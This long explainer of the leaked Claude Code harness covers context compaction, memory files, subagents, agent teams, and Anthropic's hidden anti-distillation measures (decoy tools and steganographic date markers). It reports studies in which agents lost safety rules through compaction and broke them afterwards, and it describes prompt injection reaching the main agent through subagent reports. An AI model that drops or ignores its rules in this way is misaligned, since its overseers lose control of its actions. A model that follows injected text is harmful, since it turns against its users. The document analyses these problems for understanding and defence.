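Developers can combine these methods. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox can run inside a container or virtual machine, and advises using `bypassPermissions` mode only in isolated environments like these. To leave the login repair running overnight, a developer could put a copy of the project in a container with no credentials or internet access and turn off the permission prompts. The worst likely outcome would be a ruined copy. Anthropic still recommends that a person review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to systems customers are using.

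## Context, compaction and memory

Every command Claude runs adds its output to the context window. Liu and colleagues list what shares that space:

- the system prompt, with details such as the state of the project's version control
- tool definitions, or only names for the deferred tools
- CLAUDE.md files and the date
- notes from earlier sessions
- the conversation: the user's messages, Claude's replies, tool results and summaries of older messages

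Most of this stays about the same size. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* lists the system prompt at 4,200 tokens in a typical session, about 2% of a 200,000-token window. But the conversation grows with every round of the loop, and much of it is file contents and command output.

Models tend to use information less well as their input gets longer. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this context rot and gives it as a reason to shorten a conversation before the context window is full.

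Claude Code keeps information in three places:

- The context is what the model receives in one call.
- The transcript is a file on the user's disk that records the whole session. Claude doesn't see it unless the harness loads messages from it.
- Memory is a set of files that carry information between sessions. People write the CLAUDE.md files, and Claude writes its own notes, called auto memory.

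According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session begins with a fresh context window. An error message from a login fix on Monday would still be in that session's transcript on Thursday, but a new session's context would include it only if someone had saved it to a memory file.

### The five compaction layers

Compaction means shortening the conversation so that it fits the window. Before each model call, the leaked harness could apply five layers of it, starting with the least disruptive:

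| Layer | What it removes from Claude's view | Extra cost | Way back | Build-time flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget reduction | Oversized tool results | Almost none | Claude can open the saved copy | None |
| Snip | The oldest stretches of conversation | Some cached text | Transcript only | HISTORY_SNIP |
| Microcompact | Old tool results | Little | Claude can run the tool again | CACHED_MICROCOMPACT, for one of its two methods |
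| Context collapse | Older messages, replaced by summaries | Probably model calls | The harness keeps the full history | CONTEXT_COLLAPSE |
| Auto-compact | Most of the conversation, replaced by one summary | A model call that reads the conversation | Transcript only | None, but users can turn it off |

After a snip, the harness's estimate of the conversation's size is too high, because it relies on the usage figure attached to Claude's latest reply, which predates the snip. The snip function therefore passes on the number of tokens it freed. Without that number, auto-compact could summarise a conversation that already fits.

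Microcompact replaces an old tool result, such as a file Claude read 30 messages ago, with a short stub. One method is based on time and runs regardless of the flag's value. *Context Compaction*, a developer's guide to the code, reports that it runs after 60 idle minutes. By then even a one-hour prompt cache has normally expired, so changing old messages wastes no cached work. The other method, which is behind the flag, seems to delete results directly from the server's cached copy. Claude Code then waits for the server's reply to find out how many tokens this saved.

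Context collapse leaves the stored history unchanged. It keeps its summaries separately and builds a shortened view of the conversation for each call. Users see no sign of it, whereas auto-compact leaves a visible summary.

Liu and colleagues describe auto-compact as the last resort after the other four layers. *Auto-Compaction*, a chapter of an online book about the source, adds that the harness turns ordinary auto-compact off when context collapse is active. Collapse starts when the conversation reaches 90% of the usable window and blocks further calls at 95%. Auto-compact would start at about 93% and destroy the detail that collapse was about to save. The harness still makes an emergency summary if the server rejects a request as too long.

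*Inside Claude Code's Source Code* lists context collapse after auto-compact. The order in the table is better supported, because Liu and colleagues trace it to a specific range of lines in query.ts. Neither account establishes which flags were on for customers. The only layers customers certainly had were budget reduction, the time-based part of microcompact, and auto-compact.

### A 200,000-token window fills up

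Suppose the login repair grows into a rewrite of the login system, with snip and context collapse off. Each round adds 2,000 tokens on average. The sizes in this example are invented, apart from the limits on the window and the restored files:

| Event | Change | Tokens in the window |
|---|---|---|
| Session starts | System prompt, tools, CLAUDE.md and notes | 15,000 |
| Claude works for 40 rounds | + 80,000 | 95,000 |
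| A full test run prints 40,000 tokens | Budget reduction leaves a preview: + 1,000 | 96,000 |
| The user returns after 90 minutes | Microcompact clears old results: − 30,000 | 66,000 |
| Claude works for 51 more rounds | + 102,000 | 168,000 |
| Auto-compact runs | 15,000 at startup, 8,000 of summary, 15,000 of restored files | 38,000 |

Without budget reduction and microcompact, the window would have held 135,000 tokens when the user returned, and auto-compact would have run after 16 more rounds instead of 51. After the summary, Claude has room for about 65 rounds before the next summary.

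Many sessions never reach that point. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions, looked for sudden drops of at least 64,000 tokens from which the conversation was slow to recover. It found at least one in 4.5% of Claude sessions and 18.4% of Codex sessions, and attributed the difference to Codex's shorter context.

### Why compaction starts near 80%

The code reserves a 13,000-token buffer before auto-compact. That buffer alone would put the trigger at 187,000 tokens, or 93.5% of a 200,000-token window. But *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that version 2.1.50 compacted at about 80%, or roughly 160,000 tokens.

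Most of the gap comes from a second reserve. The model needs room to write the summary, so the harness first sets aside 20,000 tokens:

200,000 − 20,000 − 13,000 = 167,000

That is 83.5% of the window. *Context & Autocompact* attributes the 20,000 to Anthropic's finding that 99.99% of summaries fitted in about 17,400 tokens. The remaining 7,000-token difference could be due to rounding, or the earlier version may have used slightly different numbers.

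Measurements support the formula. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Code with its default window compacted at a median of 168,000 tokens. With the window set to 110,000, the median was 78,000, close to the formula's prediction of 77,000. A small overshoot is expected because the harness checks the context size between rounds, and the last round can push it past the limit. The study appeared in October, so the formula probably still applied well after the leak.

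The reserves are fixed, so the percentage at which compaction triggers depends on the size of the context window. With a million-token window, the same formula gives 967,000 tokens, or 96.7%. Anthropic now says the trigger depends on the model and configuration, and users can lower it with a command such as `/autocompact 500k`.

The harness can also summarise long conversations earlier, while the user is away. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes this idle compaction, which is on by default and runs when the user leaves a conversation of at least 200,000 tokens for about an hour. It happens only with the one-hour prompt cache, which suggests it is meant to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation when the user comes back.

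### Writing the summary

For a full summary, the harness sends Claude the conversation with a request for nine sections: the user's requests, technical concepts, files and code, errors and fixes, problem solving, all the user's messages, pending tasks, current work and the next step. In the login rewrite, the errors section should stop Claude from repeating a fix that failed.

Claude first goes through the conversation in order and writes an analysis, then writes the summary. The harness deletes the analysis before the new context begins, so it can improve the summary without taking up space there.

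The summary doesn't have to preserve every file, because the harness rereads up to five of them afterwards, with a limit of 5,000 tokens each. This gives Claude the current text instead of a summary of it. Anthropic's documentation still describes these limits, and says that the harness chooses the most recently modified files and restores only the path of any file over the token limit.

The summary request can also use the prompt cache if it begins with the same text as the main conversation. Anthropic tested this in January 2026. According to a code comment quoted by Liu and colleagues, the version that didn't reuse the main conversation's cache had a "98% cache miss" and accounted for about 0.76% of "fleet cache_creation". That probably means 0.76% of all tokens Claude Code's users wrote to the cache, a lot for an operation that most sessions never need. At standard cache prices, processing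 a 167,000-token conversation costs as much as about 209,000 ordinary tokens on a miss and 16,700 on a hit. A remote flag determined which version each user got, so the leaked files don't show how many users had the cheaper one.

The summary request begins and ends with a ban on using tools, probably also because it reuses the cache. To match the cached text, the request has to include the tool definitions, even though Claude must not use them. According to a comment in the code, 2.79% of summaries on Sonnet 4.6 failed because the model tried to call a tool anyway.

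*Auto-Compaction* quotes a comment from March 10, 2026, that reports 1,279 sessions with at least 50 failed summaries in a row, including one with 3,272. These sessions wasted about 250,000 API calls a day because the harness kept trying to shorten conversations that wouldn't shrink enough. In the snapshot, the harness stops trying after three consecutive failures, though the user can still run `/compact` by hand.

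### Are five layers better than one?

Many other harnesses manage context only by summarising it, while Claude Code uses five layers. Liu and colleagues defend this design by arguing that no single method suits every kind of pressure on the context window, but they concede that the interactions between layers make the harness's behaviour hard to predict.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) compares several compaction methods in one harness, OpenCode, on long research and programming tasks. None did better than a plain summary. Clearing old tool results before summarising, much as microcompact does, made little difference to the scores. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult didn't help either. With that file, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

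Models with million-token windows had similar scores whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. This is evidence against compacting early to avoid context rot, at least in that range. The experiment used few tasks and ran each one twice per configuration, so it could have missed small effects.

*CliffCompaction* (2026) is more critical of Claude Code's method and proposes a different way of removing old context, which it tests inside Claude Code with the model GLM 5.3 Flash. The new method solved 76.7% of a set of terminal tasks, with conversations peaking at about 45,000 tokens on average. Auto-compact solved 71.0% at the same size and 73.0% with its default 200,000-token window. The test covered only one model and one benchmark, but it suggests that a summary isn't always the best choice.

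The cheap layers are therefore easier to justify as a way to cut costs than as a way to improve results. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Lindenbauer and colleagues in which replacing old tool output with placeholders cost less than summarising and let the agent solve as many problems.

### Four levels of CLAUDE.md

The harness loads instruction files from four levels, in this order:

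1. Managed: a company's instructions for everyone on the machine, in a system folder.
2. User: one person's preferences for all projects.
3. Project: the team's instructions, which it shares through version control.
4. Local: one person's private notes on this project, in CLAUDE.local.md.

The harness also loads instruction files from every folder on the path from the top of the disk down to the working directory, with the nearest files last. It loads instructions in folders below the working directory only when Claude reads a file there. For example, if the login code is in its own folder with a CLAUDE.md, those instructions take up no context space until Claude opens the code.

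When two instruction files conflict, the harness gives Claude both without resolving the conflict. For example, if the user's file specifies tabs and the project's file specifies spaces, the project's instruction comes later, where the developers expect it to get more attention. A company's instructions come first, in the weakest position, so a company that needs to prevent something is better off using a deny rule.

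The harness delivers all of this as a user message at the start of the conversation, outside the system prompt. Liu and colleagues infer from this that Claude's compliance is "probabilistic rather than guaranteed". The conclusion is right, but the placement at most changes how often Claude complies, because Claude can also fail to follow the system prompt.

Anthropic's current documentation gives the same load order. An AGENTS.md file, which other coding agents also read, can now be used instead of CLAUDE.md.

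### Choosing which notes to load

Claude's own notes could eventually fill the window if the harness loaded them all. Instead, a model scans the headers of the memory files and picks up to five that look relevant. The harness fetches them in the background while the turn is under way. (The snapshot also contains unreleased code for tidying these notes between sessions.)

The model chooses files by their headers. For the login repair, it might choose a file headed "How to start the test database", but it would probably miss the same advice in a file headed "Notes from March".

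Many other memory systems use embeddings to search by meaning. Such a search could find one useful paragraph in that badly named file, whereas Claude Code loads or skips whole files. But Claude Code's users can read, edit and delete every note with an ordinary text editor, and there is no index to keep up to date. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often the model picks the right files.

### Transcripts and resuming

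The harness writes each message, tool result and compaction to the transcript as it happens. The transcript is a text file with one record per line, and the harness almost always adds new records to the end instead of changing existing ones, though Liu and colleagues note some clean-up operations as exceptions. Compaction therefore never erases earlier messages from the transcript. A password printed by a command would also stay in the file after it was no longer in Claude's context.

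Because the harness adds records without rewriting old ones, keeping some recent messages during compaction creates a small problem. Each record includes the identifier of the message before it, and the first kept message may follow one that the summary has replaced. The harness leaves the kept message's record unchanged and writes a boundary marker with the identifiers needed to reconnect the chain. When it loads the session, it uses the marker to link the kept messages to the summary.

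To resume a session, the harness replays the transcript, and Claude receives the latest summary and everything after it. The user can also fork the session to try a second approach to the login rewrite while keeping the first. Either way, the user has to grant session permissions again.

The harness also saves copies of files so that the user can restore earlier versions. These copies are separate from the transcript, and restoring them doesn't undo a command's other effects, such as a change to a database.

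A database would make old sessions easier to search, but it would be another program to install and maintain. With a text file, a developer can use ordinary tools to find out what Claude did.

### Do rules survive compaction?

Losing an instruction such as "don't touch the production database" is worse than losing an old test result. Claude can rerun the test in a few seconds, but it has nowhere to reread the instruction and no sign that it is missing.

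*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) measured this loss. The study took 20 sets of agent instructions from public GitHub repositories and had several models compress them to half their length, with a prompt to keep every safety rule and command word for word. With Claude Code's `/compact` on Sonnet 4.6, 83% of the commands and 53% of the safety rules survived one round. After five rounds, 10% of the safety rules remained. Models from OpenAI and the larger Opus 4.7 kept between 45% and 52% of the rules in one round, so the weakness isn't specific to Sonnet.

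These figures don't measure how often Claude Code's users lose their rules. The test compressed instruction files, but the harness keeps the main CLAUDE.md files out of the history it summarises and supplies them again afterwards. The test also set a strict length limit for summaries and cut off any excess before scoring, so a rule near the end of an overlong summary counted as lost. The nine-section summary request in the leaked code sets no such limit, and it asks for all the user's messages, which should protect rules the user has typed.

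The five-round result is also hard to interpret, but the rules were probably lost to repeated rewriting rather than to a lack of room. Halving a text five times would leave about 3% of it, and few rules could survive that under any method. Yet the remedy that Zerhoudi and colleagues propose kept 96% of the rules through the same five rounds, and only 80% when it compressed a text to a tenth of its size in one step. The text in the five-round test therefore probably didn't shrink to 3%, and still had room for the rules.

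The proposed remedy, Knowledge Triage, sorts each line into one of five types: rules, procedures, facts, preferences and past events. It copies rules and procedures unchanged and compresses or drops the rest. A final check restores any rules missing from the result and marks the result unsafe if they don't fit. When Knowledge Triage cut the text to half its length, it kept all the rules but only about half of the facts and preferences.

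The perfect score is partly circular, because the researchers used a classifier to decide which lines counted as rules, and the method protects the lines that a classifier labels as rules. In practice, the method can lose any rule the classifier misses. Statements such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin" are hard to recognise as rules because they don't look like orders. An ordinary model prompt caught 62% of such statements, and a prompt to check whether removing the line could make some action unsafe caught 90%.

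A test of behaviour avoids some of this circularity. In 200 medical scenarios, agents made the right decision 97.0% of the time with Knowledge Triage and 92.5% with Sonnet's summaries. Those summaries had lost 19% of the rules, so losing a rule did not always lead to a wrong decision. Zerhoudi and colleagues also warn that private companies' instructions may differ from those on GitHub. They ran the five-round test on only two of the four model families.

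Other studies found the same weakness in more realistic conditions. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. In *Governance Decay* (2026), agents broke their rules in none of the tests before compaction and in 78% after four rounds. Copying the rules unchanged into each new context reduced violations to zero.

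Claude Code's users can do much the same by putting a rule in the project's main CLAUDE.md, which the harness reloads after each summary. Anthropic warns that compaction summarises away instructions from folders below the working directory, and rules that apply only to certain files, until Claude next uses a matching file. If the rule about the production database is in the database folder's CLAUDE.md, Claude could run a shell command against that database after a summary without opening a file in that folder, so the rule would not have been reloaded. The rule is safer in the main file, backed by a deny rule for commands that could damage the database.

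## Subagents and coordination

Claude can keep file contents out of its context by giving part of the work to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window. Suppose during the login repair Claude needs to know which parts of the project call the login code. If it read thirty files itself, all that text would stay in its context. A subagent could instead read the files and report back in a few paragraphs.

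A skill, by contrast, adds instructions to the current context, and Claude does the work there. A separate session, such as one the user opens in another terminal window, also has its own context, but the user runs it independently. A subagent works for the session that started it and returns its result there.

### The Agent tool

Claude starts a subagent through an ordinary tool call. The Agent tool takes a written task and, optionally, a subagent type and settings for isolation, permissions and the working directory. The harness then starts another run of the agent loop with its own messages. The subagent's final reply goes back to the parent as the result. In the current version, most subagents run in the background, so the result reaches Claude in a later message.

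Liu and colleagues found up to six built-in types in the snapshot, depending on the flags:

- Explore searches and reads code, without the tools for editing files.
- Plan writes a structured plan.
- General-purpose has a broad set of tools for other work.
- Claude Code Guide helps users learn the program.
- Verification runs tests and other checks (the build process removed it from customers' copies).
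- Statusline-setup configures the terminal's status line.

Users can define more subagent types, each in a Markdown file. The body of the file becomes the subagent's system prompt, and a header sets options such as its tools, model and maximum number of rounds. A team could define a security reviewer that runs on a cheaper model and can only read files.

### Why only a summary comes back

The parent receives the subagent's final text and some metadata. The harness saves the rest of the subagent's conversation in a separate transcript file, where a developer can inspect it.

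Suppose the main conversation holds 50,000 tokens and Claude starts three Explore subagents. Each builds up 40,000 tokens of searches and file contents, then writes a 1,000-token report:

| | Reports only | Full transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Main conversation before | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Added by the three subagents | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| Main conversation after | 53,000 | 170,000 |

In a 200,000-token window, auto-compact starts at about 167,000 tokens. The full transcripts would trigger it immediately, whereas the reports leave room for another 114,000 tokens.

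Subagents still have to process the files, so delegation saves money later, when the harness resends the main conversation with every call. If cache reads cost 10% of the normal price, carrying the full transcripts through 50 more calls in a million-token window would cost as much as 600,000 tokens at the normal price, compared with 15,000 for the reports.

The disadvantage is that details can get lost. If a subagent notices that the login test depends on the computer's time zone but leaves this out of its report, Claude may look for the bug in the wrong place. Claude can resume many subagents to ask for more detail. But according to Anthropic's documentation, it can't resume Explore or Plan, so it has to start a new Explore subagent to ask a follow-up question.

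Details can also get lost when Claude hands a task to a subagent. The Explore and Plan subagents start without the CLAUDE.md files, which makes them faster and cheaper. If CLAUDE.md tells Claude to ignore a folder of outside code, Claude has to repeat that instruction in the task, or the subagent may spend its time searching there.

### Fresh contexts and forks

Most types of subagent start with a fresh context. Claude writes a task description, but the subagent doesn't receive the earlier conversation or the contents of files Claude has read. A fork instead starts with a copy of the whole conversation and has the same system prompt, tools and model as its parent. Its first call therefore begins with exactly the same text as the parent's and can reuse the parent's prompt cache.

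To protect that match, the leaked harness passed the parent's finished system prompt to the child instead of rebuilding it, because a remote flag could have changed in the meantime and altered the text.

Whether a fork is cheaper depends on how much of the conversation the subagent needs. Suppose the main conversation is 80,000 tokens long, a fresh subagent starts with 10,000, and each makes ten calls. At standard cache prices, leaving out the new work that both would do:

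- Fork: 10 × 80,000 × 0.10 = 80,000
- Fresh: 10,000 × 1.25 + 9 × 10,000 × 0.10 = 21,500
- Fresh, if it has to read 40,000 tokens of files after its first call to catch up: about 104,000

A fork therefore suits a task that depends on most of the conversation so far, such as writing tests for code discussed there at length. It is a poor choice for checking that code, because it also inherits any mistaken assumptions from the conversation.

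OpenAI's Codex CLI has an option in between. Barbaste and colleagues report that a Codex subagent can inherit the whole conversation or only the most recent turns. In either case, Codex keeps the messages and final answers but drops the intermediate tool calls and reasoning.

In the snapshot, forks depended on a flag. Anthropic has since turned them on by default, in the interactive terminal from version 2.1.232 and more widely from 2.1.302. A fork can't start another fork, but subagents can start subagents of their own, up to three layers below the main conversation by default. Claude can't start another subagent while 20 are running, unless the user changes the limit.

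### Separate copies of the files

A subagent has its own context, but by default it works in the same folder as its parent, so two subagents that edit the login code at once can overwrite each other's changes.

To prevent this, the harness can give a subagent a Git worktree, a second working copy of the repository in its own folder. Two subagents could then try different fixes, and Claude could compare them before merging one. In the snapshot, Anthropic's staff could also run a subagent on a remote machine.

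A worktree needs no software beyond Git and takes less setup than the containers that OpenHands and SWE-Agent use, but it isolates less. Two subagents in separate worktrees can still interfere with each other if their tests use the same database.

According to Barbaste and colleagues, the harness also gives each subagent its own copy of the parent's cache of file contents, and background subagents keep their own count of refused permissions. If the user cancels the parent, the subagent stops too, but cancelling a subagent doesn't stop the parent.

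### Which permissions a subagent gets

A subagent normally inherits the main conversation's rules and permission mode. Its definition can set a different mode, but Anthropic lets the main conversation's mode override it in many cases:

| Main conversation's mode | Subagent's mode |
|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto` | The same mode, whatever its definition sets |
| `plan` | `plan` |
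| `default` or `dontAsk` | The mode in its definition, except `bypassPermissions` |

The first row was already in the leaked code. Liu and colleagues explain that these three modes represent the user's explicit choice between safety and autonomy. That reason is weaker now that most new sessions start in auto mode without the user choosing it. Because of this default, a subagent's own mode setting also has no effect in most new sessions. A team that wants a reviewer to leave files alone should remove the editing and shell tools from the reviewer's definition.

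In the snapshot, a subagent inherited the approvals the user had given during the session unless the code that started it supplied a list of allowed tools. That list replaced the session's approvals, but approvals a developer had set through the SDK still applied.

Background subagents in the snapshot usually couldn't ask the user anything, so the harness refused any action that needed approval. Now the approval request appears in the main session with the subagent's name. If the user grants permission for the rest of the session, it also covers the main conversation, which is easy to overlook when answering a request about one small task.

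Hermes gives a subagent only tools that its parent also has. Claude Code allows a subagent's definition to connect an MCP server that the main conversation doesn't use. This keeps the server's tool definitions out of the main context, but it also lets a subagent reach services its parent can't.

A subagent's report can also carry a prompt injection from a web page into the main conversation. The current harness scans reports for text that imitates the harness's own messages or mentions permission settings, and flags any it finds. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the subagent's work and report before Claude receives them. Any tool call Claude makes because of the report still goes through the normal permission checks.

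### Coordinator mode

In ordinary delegation, Claude decides when to use a subagent and does much of the work itself. The snapshot also contained a coordinator mode, in which Claude only directs other agents, called workers. According to Claude Code Internals, an online guide to the code, the mode required both a build-time flag and an environment variable (a setting outside the program). The coordinator lost direct access to files and the shell but kept four tools, including those for starting, messaging and stopping workers.

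Its system prompt described four phases. For the login repair, they would go as follows:

1. Research: one worker reads the login code while another looks for related tests.
2. Synthesis: the coordinator reads both reports, works out the cause and writes instructions with exact files and line numbers.
3. Implementation: a worker makes the change. Only one worker at a time may edit a given set of files.
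4. Verification: a new worker tests the result.

The coordinator has to synthesize the workers' findings itself. openedclaude, another analysis of the leak, quotes the instruction: "Never write 'based on your findings' or 'based on the research.'" A worker with a fresh context hasn't seen the other workers' findings, so a task like "fix the bug based on your findings" would force it to repeat the research or guess. The rule addresses one of the main weaknesses of summaries, but it exists only in the prompt.

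Workers could use 16 tools, including those for reading and editing files, searching, and running commands. They didn't have the Agent tool, so they couldn't start workers of their own. The harness added their reports to the coordinator's conversation as XML notifications.

### Agent teams

Subagents mostly report to whichever agent started them. In an agent team, several full Claude Code sessions share a task list and can message each other. The lead session creates the tasks and starts the other members. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams as experimental, and they are off by default.

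The task list is a set of files on the user's disk. If two members tried to claim "update the login tests" at once, both might see it as free and start work. The harness prevents this with a lock file. One member obtains the lock and records its claim, while the other waits and then finds the task taken. Messages also go through files, with one mailbox for each member. A separate coordination server could handle more traffic, but plain files have the same advantages here as they do for transcripts.

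The lock prevents two members from claiming the same task, but members with different tasks can still edit the same file and overwrite each other's work, so Anthropic advises giving each member its own files. Members also sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks any task that depends on it.

Team members start with the lead's permission mode, unless that mode is `dontAsk`, and their permission questions appear in the lead's session. A member can't approve an action for another member or get around a refusal by asking another member to perform the refused action.

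According to Anthropic, a team uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when its members run in plan mode. Anthropic doesn't say how large the teams behind that figure were, and token use grows roughly in proportion to team size. Anthropic recommends starting with three to five members and using the cheaper Sonnet model for them. When a member in plan mode submits a plan, the harness approves it immediately, without the lead reviewing it.

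### When delegation is worth the cost

The best-known evidence for multi-agent systems is Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, from June 2025. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, a lead agent with subagents did 90.2% better than a single agent. But token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the gain may have come from using more tokens. Anthropic also cautioned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research tasks do, and that models were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

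*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) separates the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra compute. It compares a team with a single agent on 134 household tasks in a text simulation. With the same number of model calls, the team did no better. With two to three times the compute, it only matched the single agent, with both solving 73.9% of the tasks. These tasks are much simpler than a software project and offer little to divide up, so the result is better evidence about teams in general than about three subagents searching a large codebase.

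*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Each of its 155 problems combines two requests that affect the same code. In a simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and another wants an option to sort it in descending order. Both requests change the same line, but a single solution can satisfy both.

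| | One agent with both requests | Two parallel agents, unaware of each other |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that need conflicting edits | 62% | 16% |
| Requests that need a shared interface | 86% | 57% |

Telling the agents about each other made little difference, and letting them communicate recovered only a small part of the loss while using more tokens. The agents usually discussed the right things, but they read messages late or didn't follow the design they had agreed on.

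This setup is harsher than a normal Claude Code team, where a lead or coordinator sees the whole job and can assign edits that would conflict to the same worker. Here, no agent began with both requests. The experiment is therefore better evidence about messages between team members than about how a lead divides the work. Agents that don't reliably act on messages will have trouble fixing a bad division of work after they start.

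Having a leader may not help much either. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that appointing one through the prompt brought no reliable improvement. Requiring agents to share information through files worked better on tasks that needed many messages, reducing output tokens by about 42% with eight agents. That supports Claude Code's shared task list, though the requirement added overhead when each agent already passed its work to the next through files.

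Delegation makes the most sense when subagents only read, because they can work in parallel without conflicting edits and their reports keep the main context small. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reviews earlier studies and similarly concludes that teams tend to help with work that divides cleanly but can do worse on closely connected steps. For the login repair, Claude could send Explore subagents to search a large project, make the edits itself, and then give a fresh subagent the original request and the finished code to check. This process is more than the repair needs if Claude has already read the file containing the bug.

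## Undisclosed and unreleased functions

The leaked snapshot also contained functions that Anthropic had not told users about. Some protected the company from copying and resale, and others recorded how people used the program. Many more were features that Anthropic had built but not released.

### Decoy tools

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company could record thousands of Claude Code sessions, including every tool call, and train its own model to imitate them. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. Five weeks before the leak, it accused three Chinese companies of secretly using Claude on a massive scale to train rival models, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*.

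*Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* describes one countermeasure in the snapshot, in which Claude Code can have Anthropic's server add definitions of fake tools to the system prompt. A recording of the login repair would then list real tools, such as Read and Edit, alongside the fake ones. A model trained on many such recordings might learn to call tools that don't exist.

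A second measure hides part of Claude's reasoning. The server replaces the text Claude writes between tool calls with a summary and attaches a cryptographic signature from which it can later restore the original. That text, such as Claude's explanation of why it opened a particular file, would be valuable training data, but someone recording the session would get only the summary. In the snapshot, the measure applied only to Anthropic staff.

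The decoys depended on a build-time flag and a remote flag, so the leaked files don't show whether any customer's requests included them. If they did, honest customers may have been slightly worse off, because extra tool definitions take up context and Claude could try to use a tool that doesn't exist. The files also don't show how much this mattered or whether the decoys ever spoiled a rival's data. Decoys work best when nobody knows about them, so the leak probably made them much less useful.

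### Checking for the genuine program

Claude Code also calculates a short code from each request's contents and attaches it to the request. Anthropic's server can use this code to check that the request came from Claude Code and not from another harness posing as it.

The purpose is mainly commercial. Anthropic charges some customers by the token and others a flat monthly price ($100 to $200 for its Max plan). Subscribers who used many tokens could save money by connecting a different harness to their subscription. In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking subscription logins from unofficial programs. In March the open-source agent OpenCode removed its Claude login, citing "anthropic legal requests", and Anthropic changed its terms to say that subscriptions were only for Claude Code and claude.ai.

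Anthropic can reasonably argue that it priced its subscriptions for its own program. Subscribers who preferred other harnesses could no longer use them with the subscriptions they were already paying for, although they could still use Claude in them at a higher price.

Developers announced that they had reproduced the check within a day of the leak. The check relied on a secret method, so it could discourage casual use of other programs but not stop a determined developer. Even before the leak, Anthropic's terms of service and its ability to close accounts were probably stronger protection.

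### Hidden markers in the date

On June 30, 2026, two developers reported another hidden function, this time in the version of Claude Code that customers were using. Reddit user LegitMichel777 found it while searching the program for a way to restore a disabled feature, according to Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés, voilà comment Anthropic protège Claude* (2026). A web developer known as Thereallo independently reached the same conclusions.

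Claude Code tells the model the date in a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, showed that the harness could change the punctuation of this sentence to carry a message. (Steganography means hiding information inside something that looks ordinary.) It did so only if the user had set Claude Code to send its requests to a server other than Anthropic's:

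| What the harness detected | How the sentence changed |
|---|---|
| The computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi | Slashes replaced the hyphens in the date |
| The server's address was on a hidden list | A different apostrophe in "Today's" |
| The address contained the name of a Chinese AI lab, such as DeepSeek | A second kind of apostrophe |
| The address was on the list and contained a lab's name | A third kind |

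Including the normal apostrophe, there are four apostrophes and two date formats. Their eight combinations could let each request carry the answers to three yes-or-no questions. A computer could easily read these differences, which a person would hardly notice.

The hidden list included large Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba, and many gateways, which are servers that pass users' requests to a model. Some gateways resell access to Claude. If a reseller forwarded a request to Anthropic, the request would seem to come from the reseller, but the prompt would still contain the marked sentence. Thereallo inferred that Anthropic's servers checked prompts for the markers, but the published code covers only the user's side.

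Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, responded within a day or so. He said the markers were an experiment, begun in March, to detect unauthorised resale and large-scale distillation. He said Anthropic had since introduced stronger measures, had been meaning to remove the markers for a while, and would do so in the July 1 release. 屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, notes that Shihipar didn't dispute the technical findings or explain why Anthropic had kept the function secret.

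Clubic dates the markers to April and found no mention of them in any release notes. Developers traced them back to at least version 2.1.91, released on April 2, which is newer than the leaked snapshot. That fits Shihipar's account if the experiment started in March and reached customers soon afterwards. Thereallo found the markers in the compressed program that any customer could install, so finding them did not require the leaked source.

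Anthropic quickly removed the code (Belanger, *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, 2026), but the episode had already damaged trust. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) called the code "spyware-like". According to Stan's *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking* (2026), Alibaba put Claude Code on its list of high-risk software. A week later, China warned users of alleged backdoors in the program and told them to uninstall it.

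The code that Thereallo published gives nobody access to a user's computer, so "backdoor" is the wrong word for the markers, at least. The accusation of "location tracking" is closer to the truth but still exaggerated, because a time zone can suggest that someone is in China but not where in the country they are. Hale (2026), in *China warns users of alleged 'security backdoor vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code*, reports that Anthropic defended the function as a security necessity. That defense is hard to reconcile with Shihipar's statement that better measures had already replaced it.

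Anthropic might have only counted marked requests, or it might have used them to close accounts. A technical post-mortem could have settled the question, but Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* points out that Anthropic had not published one.

### Should measures against copying be secret?

The case for keeping the markers secret is that dishonest resellers would find them harder to remove. Thereallo suggested that Claude Code could send the same information in a labelled, publicly documented field, but a reseller could easily delete that field. Banks don't publish their fraud checks for the same reason. The markers also revealed little about anyone, and they were inactive for users who connected directly to Anthropic.

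Thereallo accepted that Anthropic had a legitimate aim and said the function wasn't malicious, but objected to hiding it in a program that can read users' files and run commands. People who give a program that much access have to trust what its developer says it does, and a hidden signal makes Anthropic's other privacy statements harder to believe.

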